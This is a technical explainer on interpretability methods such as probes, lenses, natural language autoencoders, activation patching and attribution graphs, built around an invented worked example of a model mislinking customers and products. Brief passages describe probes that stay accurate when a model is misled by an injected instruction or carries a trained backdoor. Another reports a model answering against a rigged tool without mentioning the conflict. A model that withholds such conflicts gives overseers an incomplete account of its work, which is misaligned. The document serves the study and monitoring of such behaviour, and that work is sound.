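The disagreement score's advantage over *predictive entropy* is unclear. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and it needs no probe or training. The disagreement score's average gain over entropy was 0.025, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.078. It was better by 0.205 in OPT-1.3B and worse by 0.133 in Pythia-410M. A team that only wants to flag doubtful answers should probably try entropy first and train a probe if that isn't good enough.

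A trained probe does at least keep working after moderate changes to the prompt. In six models, a frozen probe kept its advantage over the model's confidence when the prompt had new nouns and action words, new filler text, or a different amount of interference. When two of these changed together, it kept the advantage in five of the six models.

### Reading whole relations from the list

All of these probes look for one answer at the last token of the prompt, so they may find nothing even if the link exists at an earlier token. In the lookback mechanism that Prakash and colleagues described, the pairing is stored at the token for the drink until the model retrieves it to answer the question. Karen's link to the lamp could likewise be intact at the token "lamp" but never reach the last token.

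*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) describes a method for extracting pairs of related words from the activations at their tokens. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Simple probes first recognise names and occupations at individual tokens. The method then matches names to occupations by comparing their activations along a small set of directions, the *binding subspace*, in which "Greg" resembles "nurse" but not "physicist". This builds on the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found earlier, since two tokens with the same ID should have similar activations along the directions that carry it.

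In the shop example, the probe would output 20 propositions such as Ordered(Karen, lamp). If it instead gave Ordered(Karen, clock), the model would probably have formed the wrong link while reading the list. If all 20 propositions were right but the model's answer was still wrong, the engineer would look at the steps after the question. A probe at the last token can't distinguish these two cases.

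Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple template sentences, and the probes still worked when the same facts appeared as short stories or in Spanish. The propositions the probes extracted also matched the text in three situations where the model's answers did not: when the prompt contained an injected instruction, when someone had trained a backdoor into the model, and when gender bias affected the answer. In all three, the model seems to have represented the text correctly but given an answer that didn't match it.

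The method needs a fixed list of relations and possible values, so it suits a shop with a product catalogue but not open-ended text. The matching step will also always find some product most similar to Karen, even if the model never linked the two, so the engineer should check how much more similar it is than the second-closest product.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Unlike probes, which can only find what someone has labeled, the *logit lens* needs no labels. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the final residual stream into logits, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. In Karen's case, the engineer could apply the lens to the last token at each layer and see whether "lamp" leads at some layers before "clock" overtakes it. All 20 products occur in the prompt and might rank high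 for that reason alone, so "lamp" has to rank above the other 19.

The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent information in the same way as the last one. This is roughly true in later layers but often false in earlier ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to think of Mars to answer "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and then "red" in later layers, but before that it shows fragments like "vah" and "valea". So if "lamp" is missing from the logit lens output at an early layer, that is almost no evidence that the model isn't representing it there.

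A variant called the *tuned lens* trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output. It can show the final answer too early, which is a drawback for debugging. On the Mars question, it showed "red" from layer 38 onward, on a scale where the last layer is 100, and mostly hid the intermediate step. On Karen's prompt, it might show "clock" long before the model had settled on it.

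The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, corrects for the differences between layers in another way. It asks how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same position t and at all later positions t′, and averages the result over about a thousand ordinary texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

readout = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

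W_U is the matrix that produces logits, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens. With J_ℓ, the output is still a ranked list of tokens, but they are the words that the activation would, on average across texts, make the model more likely to produce at some point.

The lens often detects intermediate steps that the model never writes down. When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" component of the activations for the "ant" component, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step prompts, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

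Their experiments also include a case where information was readable but the model didn't use it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in four kinds of task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. Seeing "lamp" in a readout is therefore a reason to try a swap, which tests whether the word affects the answer.

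The lens can also fail to show information that the model has. Given a text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its own lines at about the right column, so it was keeping track of the length. But no numbers appeared in the lens until a question made the model report or use the count.

For questions about connections, the lens's most serious limitation is that it shows words without showing how they belong together. A readout with "Karen", "Louis", "lamp" and "clock" fits either pairing. The lens is most useful at the last token, where only one product should stand out, and it can't replace propositional probes on the list itself. It also works in single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "ext", and some readouts make no sense.

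Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, found that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct next token lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Gurnee and colleagues had reported the same weakness in their own models and consider it harmless, because they didn't design the lens to predict the next token. But the post also found that the Jacobian lens did worse on a test that should have favored it. The post's lens was fitted on at most 150 texts, but Gurnee and colleagues needed only 10 to beat the logit lens in Sonnet 4.5, so the small sample probably doesn't fully explain the result. GPT-2 may just be too small or too old. Neel Nanda, however, independently replicated some of the original findings in an open-weight model, as reported in a set of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026).

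In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions in the original average contribute very noisy gradients, so the new version groups similar activations, computes a separate J for each group, and combines these with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also borrows a change to the gradient calculation from the R-lens, another variant, which according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* gives cleaner readings in early layers. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably, but present the work as preliminary. The J++ lens also filters out tokens that it treats as spurious, so the engineer should check that "lamp" and "clock" aren't among them.

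### Natural language autoencoders

A ranked list of words leaves a lot to the reader's imagination. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get whole paragraphs instead. They train two language models together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

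error = ‖h − rebuilt h‖²

The autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The text they produce can suggest explanations that nobody would have thought to build a probe for. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491, the correct answer, without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that number. A separate method that traces how internal features influence the output supported this account.

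But nothing in the autoencoder's training rewards true statements, and many of its statements are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for Opus 4.6, claims about the general theme of a text were plausible 64% of the time, claims about a particular person or thing 28%, and claims about details 24%. An autoencoder might reliably reveal that the model is reading a list of orders and still be wrong about a detail such as "Karen ordered the lamp."

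A good reconstruction doesn't make the text trustworthy either. In the post's experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers trained one autoencoder on deliberately false explanations before the main training. It still recovered 68% of the variance, though only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. A normal autoencoder recovered 70%, with 7.6% of its claims plausible. The model and the training set were both small, so larger autoencoders may do better, as the Opus figures suggest.

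Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighboring tokens, because those claims are more often true. They also note that the model writing the text could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Training takes a lot of compute, and the main stage for Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. For a fault like Karen's, where the engineer already knows the two competing answers, a linear probe takes far less compute and answers the question more directly.

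## Finding where the connection is lost

A probe may show that the model still represents "lamp" when it answers "clock", but it can't show which step went wrong. To find that step, an engineer can use *activation patching*, which means taking an activation from a run in which the model answers correctly, putting it in the same place in the run that fails, and checking whether the answer changes.

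That requires a prompt that the model answers correctly. The model also got the prompt with the two products swapped wrong, so the engineer's script changes one other customer's name at a time until the model gets Karen's order right. Suppose changing Tina, on line 10, to Nora is enough (this and all the other results for Karen's list are invented). The right answer is still "lamp", and the two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ only in a name that shouldn't affect the answer.

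### Patching step by step

For Karen's list, the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda describe looks like this:

1. Run the working prompt and store the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. Run the failing prompt and record the logits for "lamp" and "clock".
3. Run the failing prompt again, but at one token and one layer, overwrite the residual stream with the stored vector from the same place. The later layers then compute their outputs from the altered vector.
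4. Record the two logits again, and repeat for the next token or layer.

The score is the change in LD that the patch causes, divided by the gap in LD between the two runs. This is the same rescaled effect as before, except that the working run replaces the counterfactual run.

LD is −0.9 in the failing run and 2.3 in the working run. When the engineer copies the vector at the last "Karen" after layer 12, LD rises to 1.5, so the effect is 2.4 / 3.2, or 0.75. The logit for "lamp" rises from 14.2 to 15.6 and the logit for "clock" falls from 15.1 to 14.1, so the patch doesn't just damage both answers. The table gives the effect for four tokens in a model with 32 layers.

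| Token | After layer 4 | After layer 12 | After layer 20 | After layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed name, line 10 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| "lamp", line 11 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Last "Karen" | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| "the", the last token | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The high values of 0.96 and 1.00 are unsurprising, because in the early layers the changed name is almost the only difference between the runs, and in the late layers the last token already holds the answer. The useful finding is the path the difference takes, reaching the last "Karen" somewhere between layers 4 and 12 and the last token by layer 20. Copying the vector at "lamp" hardly helps at any layer. The model may therefore have processed Karen's own line well enough but made its error when matching the question to the list.

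Lines 1 to 9 need no patching, because the two runs are identical up to the changed name. The choice of prompts matters for the same reason. If the engineer had changed a name on line 12 instead, the activations at "lamp" would also have been identical, and patching could not have found a fault there.

### Restoring a failing run or breaking a working one

The engineer can also copy activations from the failing run into the working one to see which of them make the answer wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda call this *noising* and call patching from the working run into the failing one *denoising*. They stress that the two are not symmetric.

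They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit for "Prize". In a run on random words, restoring the head's output has no effect because the word "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output alone is enough to recover the answer. In a working run, breaking any one of these parts spoils the answer, so breaking finds every part of the circuit, while restoring finds only the neuron.

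When two heads can each supply the answer, restoring either one repairs a failing run. Breaking only one of them in a working run has little effect, because the other still supplies the answer.

To retrieve Karen's product, the model probably needs several things at once, including a usable tag at "lamp" and a pointer that matches it. If both were faulty, restoring only one could have no effect. The low scores for "lamp" in the table are so only weak evidence that its tag is fine, and the engineer should also try breaking the tag in the working run.

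A high score for the vector copied after layer 12 shows that the later layers can produce "lamp" when they get good input, so the fault arises at or before layer 12. It doesn't show that layer 12 itself is at fault, because the copied vector contains whatever the first twelve layers of the working run wrote there.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The right answer to both of Karen's prompts is "lamp", so a successful patch is ambiguous. The copied vector might contain a correct pointer to Karen's line, or just the word "lamp".

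To test whether the copied vector holds a pointer or the finished word, the engineer gives the working list new products, so that Karen's right answer there is "sofa", and leaves the failing list unchanged. The patched model should answer "lamp" if the vector holds a pointer and "sofa" if it holds the finished word. Prakash and colleagues ran a similar test with beer and tea.

The usual score for this kind of test is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

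IIA = patches that give the predicted answer / all patches

Suppose the engineer tries 100 such pairs of lists, copying the vector at the last token after layer 20. The model answers "lamp" in 68 cases and "sofa" in 7. The pointer explanation then has an IIA of 68% and the finished-word explanation 7%, compared with the 5% expected from guessing among 20 products. If the engineer copies the vector after layer 28 instead, the figures might be 2% and 96%.

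Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends on the explanation being tested as well as the place in the model being patched, since the same patch can score high under one prediction and low under another. Like accuracy, IIA misses changes too small to alter the top answer, so the engineer should also record the effect on the logit difference (LD).

### From layers to single heads

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream, then moving to smaller components. The table for the Karen example leaves eight layers to search at the last "Karen". With 32 heads per layer, the search takes 256 patches, each replacing one head's output at that token. Suppose two heads stand out, with effects of 0.34 and 0.21.

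The next step is to find out whether those heads attend to the wrong place or copy the wrong content. An ordinary patch doesn't distinguish between these errors. It also affects everything downstream, so it can't show whether one head acts on another directly or through other components in between.

*Path patching* can separate the routes through which one component affects later ones. It copies the component's output from the other run but passes it to only one chosen later component, sometimes only to its query or only to its values. The rest of the later component's input stays the same, and its new output feeds into the rest of the run.

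Suppose a head at the last token attends to "clock" when it should attend to "lamp". If replacing its query with one from a working run moves its attention to "lamp", the original query was wrong. If replacing the keys moves it, the query was fine but the original keys made "lamp" hard to match. If only replacing the values helps, the head attended to a suitable place but retrieved the wrong content.

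### Following a swap between boxes

Karen's list is static, but many texts describe changes. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) applies this sequence of methods to stories in which two boxes swap contents. Box R starts with a rabbit, Box S with a sock and Box T with a toy. After R and S swap contents, the model has to identify what is in Box R. Most of the detailed results come from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

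They compared two hypotheses. Under a *global state update*, the model rewrites the pairings as soon as it reads about the swap, so Box R is already linked to the sock when the question arrives. Under *retrieval-conditioned rebinding*, the original pairings stay in place and the model applies the swap only when it looks for the answer. If the three pairs have the indices 0, 1 and 2, a question about the box with index k makes the model look for the object with index ρ(k), where

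ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

Box R has index 0, so the model looks for the object with index 1, which is the sock.

The hypotheses predict different routes for the word "sock". If the model rewrote the pairings, the word should travel through an updated entry for Box R. Oh and Demberg patched the residual stream token by token over 300 examples, varying the box in the question, its swap partner and the object in separate experiments. Information about the object went straight from its first mention to the end of the prompt, in the later layers. Information about the boxes first passed through tokens in and after the swap sentence. These results fit the second hypothesis.

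They also copied the activation at the full stop after the swap sentence. If a complete updated state existed there, the copy should have changed the answers about all three boxes. It had a limited effect on the box in question, whereas copying the activation at the colon after "Answer" had a stronger effect for every box. The pattern held with five boxes and an extra swap. This doesn't completely rule out the first hypothesis, because copying the activation at one full stop would miss an updated state spread over several tokens. But *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* also concluded that models gather the relevant facts only once they have the question.

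Oh and Demberg found the heads involved by path patching backwards from the answer. They replaced each head's contribution with one from a prompt with scrambled pairings and kept the heads whose replacement lowered the right object's probability most. They then searched for heads that fed into those. After five rounds, they dropped every head that contributed less than 1%, which left 38 of the model's 672 heads, in four groups.

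| Group, in order of operation | Apparent role | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Swap position transmitter | Passes on which boxes the swap involves | 1 |
| Position updater | Attends to the box position that applies after the swap | 9 |
| Dereferencer | Uses that position to direct the search for the object | 17 |
| Answer retriever | Attends to the object and raises its logit | 11 |

When they kept the circuit's 38 heads and replaced the output of all others with an average, the model still chose the right object in 89% of 300 new examples. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about what guessing among three objects would give. However, the circuit matches the full model somewhat less closely than its accuracy suggests. The right object led the others by an average of 8.87 logits in the full model but only 2.76 with the 38 heads.

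The last experiment separates an address from its content. Oh and Demberg ran the model on a second prompt and copied only one group's attention weights at the final colon into the original run. In one version, the second prompt had new objects, including an egg, in the same places. In the other, its answer was in the first pair on the list, where the original prompt has the rabbit. If the group's attention selects an address, this version should make the model favour "rabbit", even though "rabbit" is the wrong answer to the original prompt and doesn't appear in the second prompt.

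For the dereferencer heads, the logit for "rabbit" rose by 6.79 and the logit for "egg" by 0.26. A rise of 6.79 multiplies a token's odds by nearly 900 against any token whose logit stays the same. This rise is the main evidence that these heads control which positions the model takes information from. The small rise for "egg" is weaker evidence, because attention weights only set how much the model takes from each position and could hardly carry the word "egg" itself.

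They then shifted the heads' queries from one index to another, as Feng and Steinhardt had done with binding IDs. The pair that received the most attention changed as predicted in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift of the same size. When they also shifted the matching keys, the figure fell to 12%, as expected if the heads compare queries with keys. This matching looked different in the Llama models that Oh and Demberg tested.

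For the shop, the result suggests that the model may still be able to retrieve a customer's old product after the text has changed the order. If the model answers with the old product, it would then have failed to redirect its search, so the engineer should patch the tokens that report the change and those in the question before looking at the original line.

### Estimating patches from gradients

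Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, while *attribution patching*, the faster approximation that Rai and colleagues describe, estimates all the effects together. Let a be an activation in the failing run, a′ the same activation in the working run, and M the metric, such as LD. Then

exact effect = M(a′) − M(a)

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

The gradient ∇M(a) measures how fast M changes when each number in a changes slightly. One backward pass through the model computes it for every component. But the resulting estimate relies on the assumption that M keeps changing at the same rate all the way from a to a′.

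That assumption fails badly for some connection errors. Suppose a head divides its attention between "clock" and "lamp", and the score for "clock" is 5 higher. "Lamp" then gets 0.7% of the attention. In the working run the scores are swapped, so the full patch would raise the weight on "lamp" by about 99 percentage points. But small changes to the original scores barely affect the weights, so the gradient estimate is a rise of less than 7 points. A head that attends strongly to the wrong word can therefore look almost irrelevant.

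*AtP* (2024) identifies this saturation as one of two main causes of missed components. The other is cancellation, when large positive and negative effects of the same component add up to almost nothing. The paper's method addresses saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them. It addresses cancellation by randomly leaving out parts of the backward pass so that the opposing effects no longer balance.

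Estimates can be poor in other cases too. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) checked 14 combinations of model and task. On the five components with the largest exact effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. One of GPT-2's duplicate token heads ranked 7th by exact patching on the Mary-and-John task but 27th by the estimate, so an engineer who followed up only the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

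Zhang and Wang add a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes:

corrected estimate = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a

H is the matrix of second derivatives, but the calculation uses only its product with δ, which takes one more backward pass. The correction moved the duplicate token head up to 12th. But on the Mary-and-John task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the patches were too large for a single step. Dividing each patch into five smaller steps lowered the error to 18%.

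The ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term can also help identify inaccurate estimates. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, this flagged 40% of all components, and most of the flags were false alarms.

Another option is to use some of the saved computing time for exact patches. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt many of the estimates' errors have the same sign. They measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. But both methods found nearly all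 of the ten most important neurons, so an engineer who only wants a shortlist can probably just estimate every component and patch the top candidates exactly. *AtP* also recommends patching random groups of the remaining components, which bounds how much the estimates could have missed.

### Attribution graphs

Patching requires a second prompt and some idea of which answers to compare. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced *attribution graphs*, which start from one prompt and one output token. The graph shows which internal features contributed to that token, and which earlier features contributed to those features.

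They first train a *transcoder*, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using millions of features. Only about a hundred of these are active at any token, and many correspond to a concept that a person can name. For the prompt under study, they freeze the attention patterns and add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions:

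contribution of feature s to feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. There can be millions of arrows, so the last step removes the minor ones. Typically, a tenth of the nodes remain and the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

A graph can reveal an intermediate step that nobody thought to look for. But the transcoder takes a lot of work to train, and the engineer still has to check the graph by intervening in the real model. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in their graphs and the actual effect of removing the first feature.

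Freezing the attention patterns is a serious problem when debugging a wrong connection, because the graph then shows that information moved from one token to another but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". The graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because that word came after an earlier "Aunt". Karen's graph would probably show that the answer "clock" came from the word "clock" on line 12, which the engineer already knew.

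Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of the missing step. They break down the residual streams behind a head's query and key into features, which splits the attention score into one term for each pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢᵀ W_QK kⱼ + bias and error terms

Here qᵢ is feature i's contribution to the residual stream at the attending token, kⱼ is feature j's contribution at the token receiving attention, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. In the Aunt Sally text, one important feature at "Sally" marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed it from the keys of the relevant heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

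In Karen's case, the engineer would compare the terms at "lamp" with the terms at "clock", because the tokens compete for attention. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the features that kept a head from attending to a token, but the tools are improving. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of models, can now generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention, using work by the group OpenMOSS. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a way to find the directions in queries and keys that carry binding information, which is closer to what the engineer needs for Karen's error.

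### How patching can mislead

A patched run mixes two computations, and the result may be unlike anything the model normally produces. The output can then change because the model is malfunctioning, which is little evidence about Karen. Replacing an activation with zeros is especially risky. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, describes such activations as unnatural by construction. Copying between two nearly identical prompts is much safer. As a control, the engineer can find a name for line 10, perhaps Ruth, that leaves the model's answer wrong. If copying from Ruth's run also restores "lamp", the patch isn't tracing what made Nora's run work.

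Backup heads cause the opposite problem by making an important component look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed. At that rate, a head that normally adds 1.0 to LD would appear to add only 0.3. Kamath and colleagues probably saw the same thing in the Aunt Sally text, where they had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to control the answer. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. The engineer can freeze the other heads' attention patterns in the same way when testing the two heads at "Karen" and see whether their effects grow. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their circuit may lack backup components, and a high faithfulness score wouldn't reveal the omission.

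A circuit found on correct answers may also have nothing to do with the errors. Gemma-2-9B made no mistakes on the box task, so its 38 heads show how the model succeeds. Llama-3.2-3B was right only 71% of the time, so Oh and Demberg repeated their query and key experiments using only the examples it answered correctly. Shifting the keys moved attention by 1.36 on their scale for those examples and by 1.32 for all examples. If 29% of the examples were errors, the average shift for errors must have been about 1.2. The dereferencer heads therefore responded almost as strongly when the model was wrong, and the cause of those errors is probably somewhere else.

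The shop's engineer can trace actual failures one by one. The test lists contained 34 next-line errors, and each needs its own working partner. Suppose restoring the last "Karen" repairs 21 of them, restoring the product on the customer's own line repairs 6, and neither repairs the other 7. An average over all 34 would make the last "Karen" look like a partial explanation for every error, when the errors probably come from at least two different faults.

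## Matching the error to a known cause

Published studies of other models suggest faults that might cause the shop's next-line errors. To use a study as a possible diagnosis, the engineer needs to know how the error appears in the model's output, what goes wrong inside the model, and which experiment would give a different result if the cause were something else. The experiment matters most because very different faults can produce the same wrong answer.

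### A neighbour's answer from a long list

The error about Karen most resembles the failures that the findings of Gur-Arieh and colleagues would predict. They found that models retrieve a paired word in three ways at once. Two of these are the *positional* mechanism, which identifies line 11 as the subject of the question and retrieves whatever product is there, and the *lexical* mechanism, which retrieves the product paired with the name "Karen", whichever line it is on.

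The *reflexive* mechanism mainly serves questions that give the item and ask for the name, such as "Who ordered the lamp?" The token "Karen" on line 11 comes before "lamp", so it can't hold anything about the lamp, and a lexical search for "lamp" would find nothing there. The token "lamp" on the list picks up a pointer to "Karen". The word "lamp" in the question retrieves this pointer, and the last token follows it to the name.

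The prompts with Ann's ale and Pete's pie separate these mechanisms because each would produce a different answer after the copy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the test on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost always determined the answer at the start and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma-2-2B. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained many of the other answers, and most of those still unexplained were near misses. The positional mechanism became less reliable in the middle as the lists grew from 3 to 20 groups.

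They then fitted a formula for the score of each item i on the list:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ_p²) + w_lex[l] · 1{i = l} + w_ref[r] · 1{i = r}

p, l and r are the places on the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred at p, with a width σ_p that depends on p. The term 1{i = l} is 1 for item l and 0 for every other item. So the lexical and reflexive terms each favour a single item, while the positional term also favours the items near p.

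To fit the weights, they averaged Gemma-2-2B's probabilities over 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. They scored the formula by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The table gives averages for a task about musicians.

| Version of the formula | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 |
| All three, but with position favouring a single item | 0.85 |
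| Spread-out position alone | 0.76 |
| No positional term | 0.67 |
| Same score for every item | 0.50 |
| Position alone, favouring a single item | 0.44 |

The last row shows the older view of how models do this. It scores below a uniform guess because it puts all the probability on one item, often the wrong one. That accounts for much of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95, since position alone reaches 0.76 when the probability is spread out.

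All of these scores come from runs in which the patch made the mechanisms disagree. In an ordinary prompt, the mechanisms should all point to Karen's line. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with the lexical or reflexive one, Gemma-2-2B consistently answered correctly. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain Karen's error.

This worked example uses invented weights. Suppose w_pos is 30 and the bell curve has a width of 1.5 lines. The positional term then adds 8.0 to the product at its centre, 6.4 to products one line away and 3.3 to products two lines away. The example leaves out the reflexive term because it matters little when the answer comes last on its line.

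| Centre of the position signal | Lexical term | "lamp" | "clock" | Other 18 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 11 (Karen) | 3.0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Line 11 (Karen) | 0.7 | 82% | 8% | 9% |
| Line 12 (Louis) | 3.0 | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| Line 12 (Louis) | 0.7 | 25% | 61% | 14% |

The model prefers "clock" to "lamp" only when the positional centre slips to line 12 and the lexical term is weak. While the centre is on line 11, "lamp" has the highest score however weak the lexical term is, though a weak term makes a wrong answer more likely if the model samples at random. If the centre slips to line 12, "clock" gets 8.0 and "lamp" gets 6.4 plus the lexical term, so "clock" scores higher whenever the lexical term is below 1.6.

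The weaker term also reproduces the shop's two logit differences. With the centre on line 12, LD is 0.7 − 1.6 = −0.9, as in the failing run, and with the centre on line 11, it is 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3, as in the working run. Two adjustable numbers can fit any two measurements, so this match isn't evidence for the diagnosis. It is also unclear whether the centre slips in real errors, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied patched runs, not the models' own mistakes.

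The engineer can test for a slip directly by copying the last-token activation from Karen's failing run into a run on a new list. In the new list, Karen is on line 5, "clock" is on line 16, and lines 11 and 12 hold products that weren't in the old list. If the model answers with the product on line 12, the position signal had slipped in the failing run. If the model answers with the product on line 11, the position was right and the fault came later. Karen's new product, on line 5, would point to the lexical signal, and "clock" would mean that the activation held either a pointer to that word or the finished answer.

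The copy has to come from the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. That layer differed between the nine models but stayed the same across tasks, so the engineer needs to find it only once per model.

### Lost in the middle

Models often find information at the start and end of a long text but miss it in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler between the groups in a list, up to 500 tokens at a time and about 10,000 in all, the lexical mechanism weakened. The position signal also almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this might explain the pattern.

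Another possible explanation is the architecture itself. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same U-shape in GPT-2 and Qwen2 before any training. Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, the earliest tokens have an outsized influence on the output, while the residual stream gives the last token a direct route to the output. In the paper's derivation, the influence of middle tokens is on the order of 1/(H − 1)! in a network with H layers, or about one part in 40 million for 12 layers. Trained models do retrieve information from the middle, so training must undo most of this handicap.

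*Lost in the Middle* (2025) instead attributes the U-shaped pattern to what models learn to retrieve. In its experiments, models trained on tasks that required recall over long distances favoured the start of the text, models trained on tasks that mostly required recent information favoured the end, and models trained on both showed the U-shaped pattern.

These explanations may all be partly right, and a built-in weakness in the middle could be why the position signal blurs there. High accuracy on the first and last customers is therefore poor evidence for any one explanation. The wrong answers are more informative, because a blurred position signal should specifically make the model answer with a neighbouring customer's product.

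It should also miss in both directions. Suppose 34 errors named the product on the line after Karen's and 19 named the one on the line before. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 5% of the time, so something may be biasing the answers toward later lines.

*Slot Machines* (2026) offers a possible reason. It reports that models hold information about more than one entity at a single token, in largely separate "slots" for the current and previous entities. At the token "clock", the current customer is Louis and the previous one is Karen. If a search for Karen matched the previous-entity slot instead of the current one, it would find "clock", which is on the line after Karen's.

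That is speculation, and some evidence is against it, since the previous-entity slot had only limited uses in the models the study tested. But the engineer can easily check it by running the list with a different name on line 11 and copying the activation at "clock" from that run into the failing one. If the model was matching Karen's name on Louis's line, it should become less likely to answer "clock". *Slot Machines* also notes that newer frontier models can do a task that the previous-entity slot couldn't support in the tested models, so they may bind words in more sophisticated ways.

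### A grid of people and facts

A list with one product per customer is unusually simple. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied short stories with three entities and four facts about each. For example, a story might give the cities where each person was born, lives, would like to be, and wouldn't like to be. They propose that the model represents each fact as a cell in a grid, with one coordinate for the entity and one for the relation. If Jose is the second person and "lives in" is the second relation, the token for the city where Jose lives has the coordinates (2, 2). To answer a question, the model computes the two coordinates and retrieves the word at that position in the grid.

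The tests used Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 stories in each of five subject areas. A linear projection from the middle layers predicted both coordinates almost perfectly, using only two to five directions. Disturbing the activations along those directions lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

They also moved activations from one cell towards the next:

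h_new = h + α Wᵀ s, where s = average of (W h_{j+1} − W h_j)

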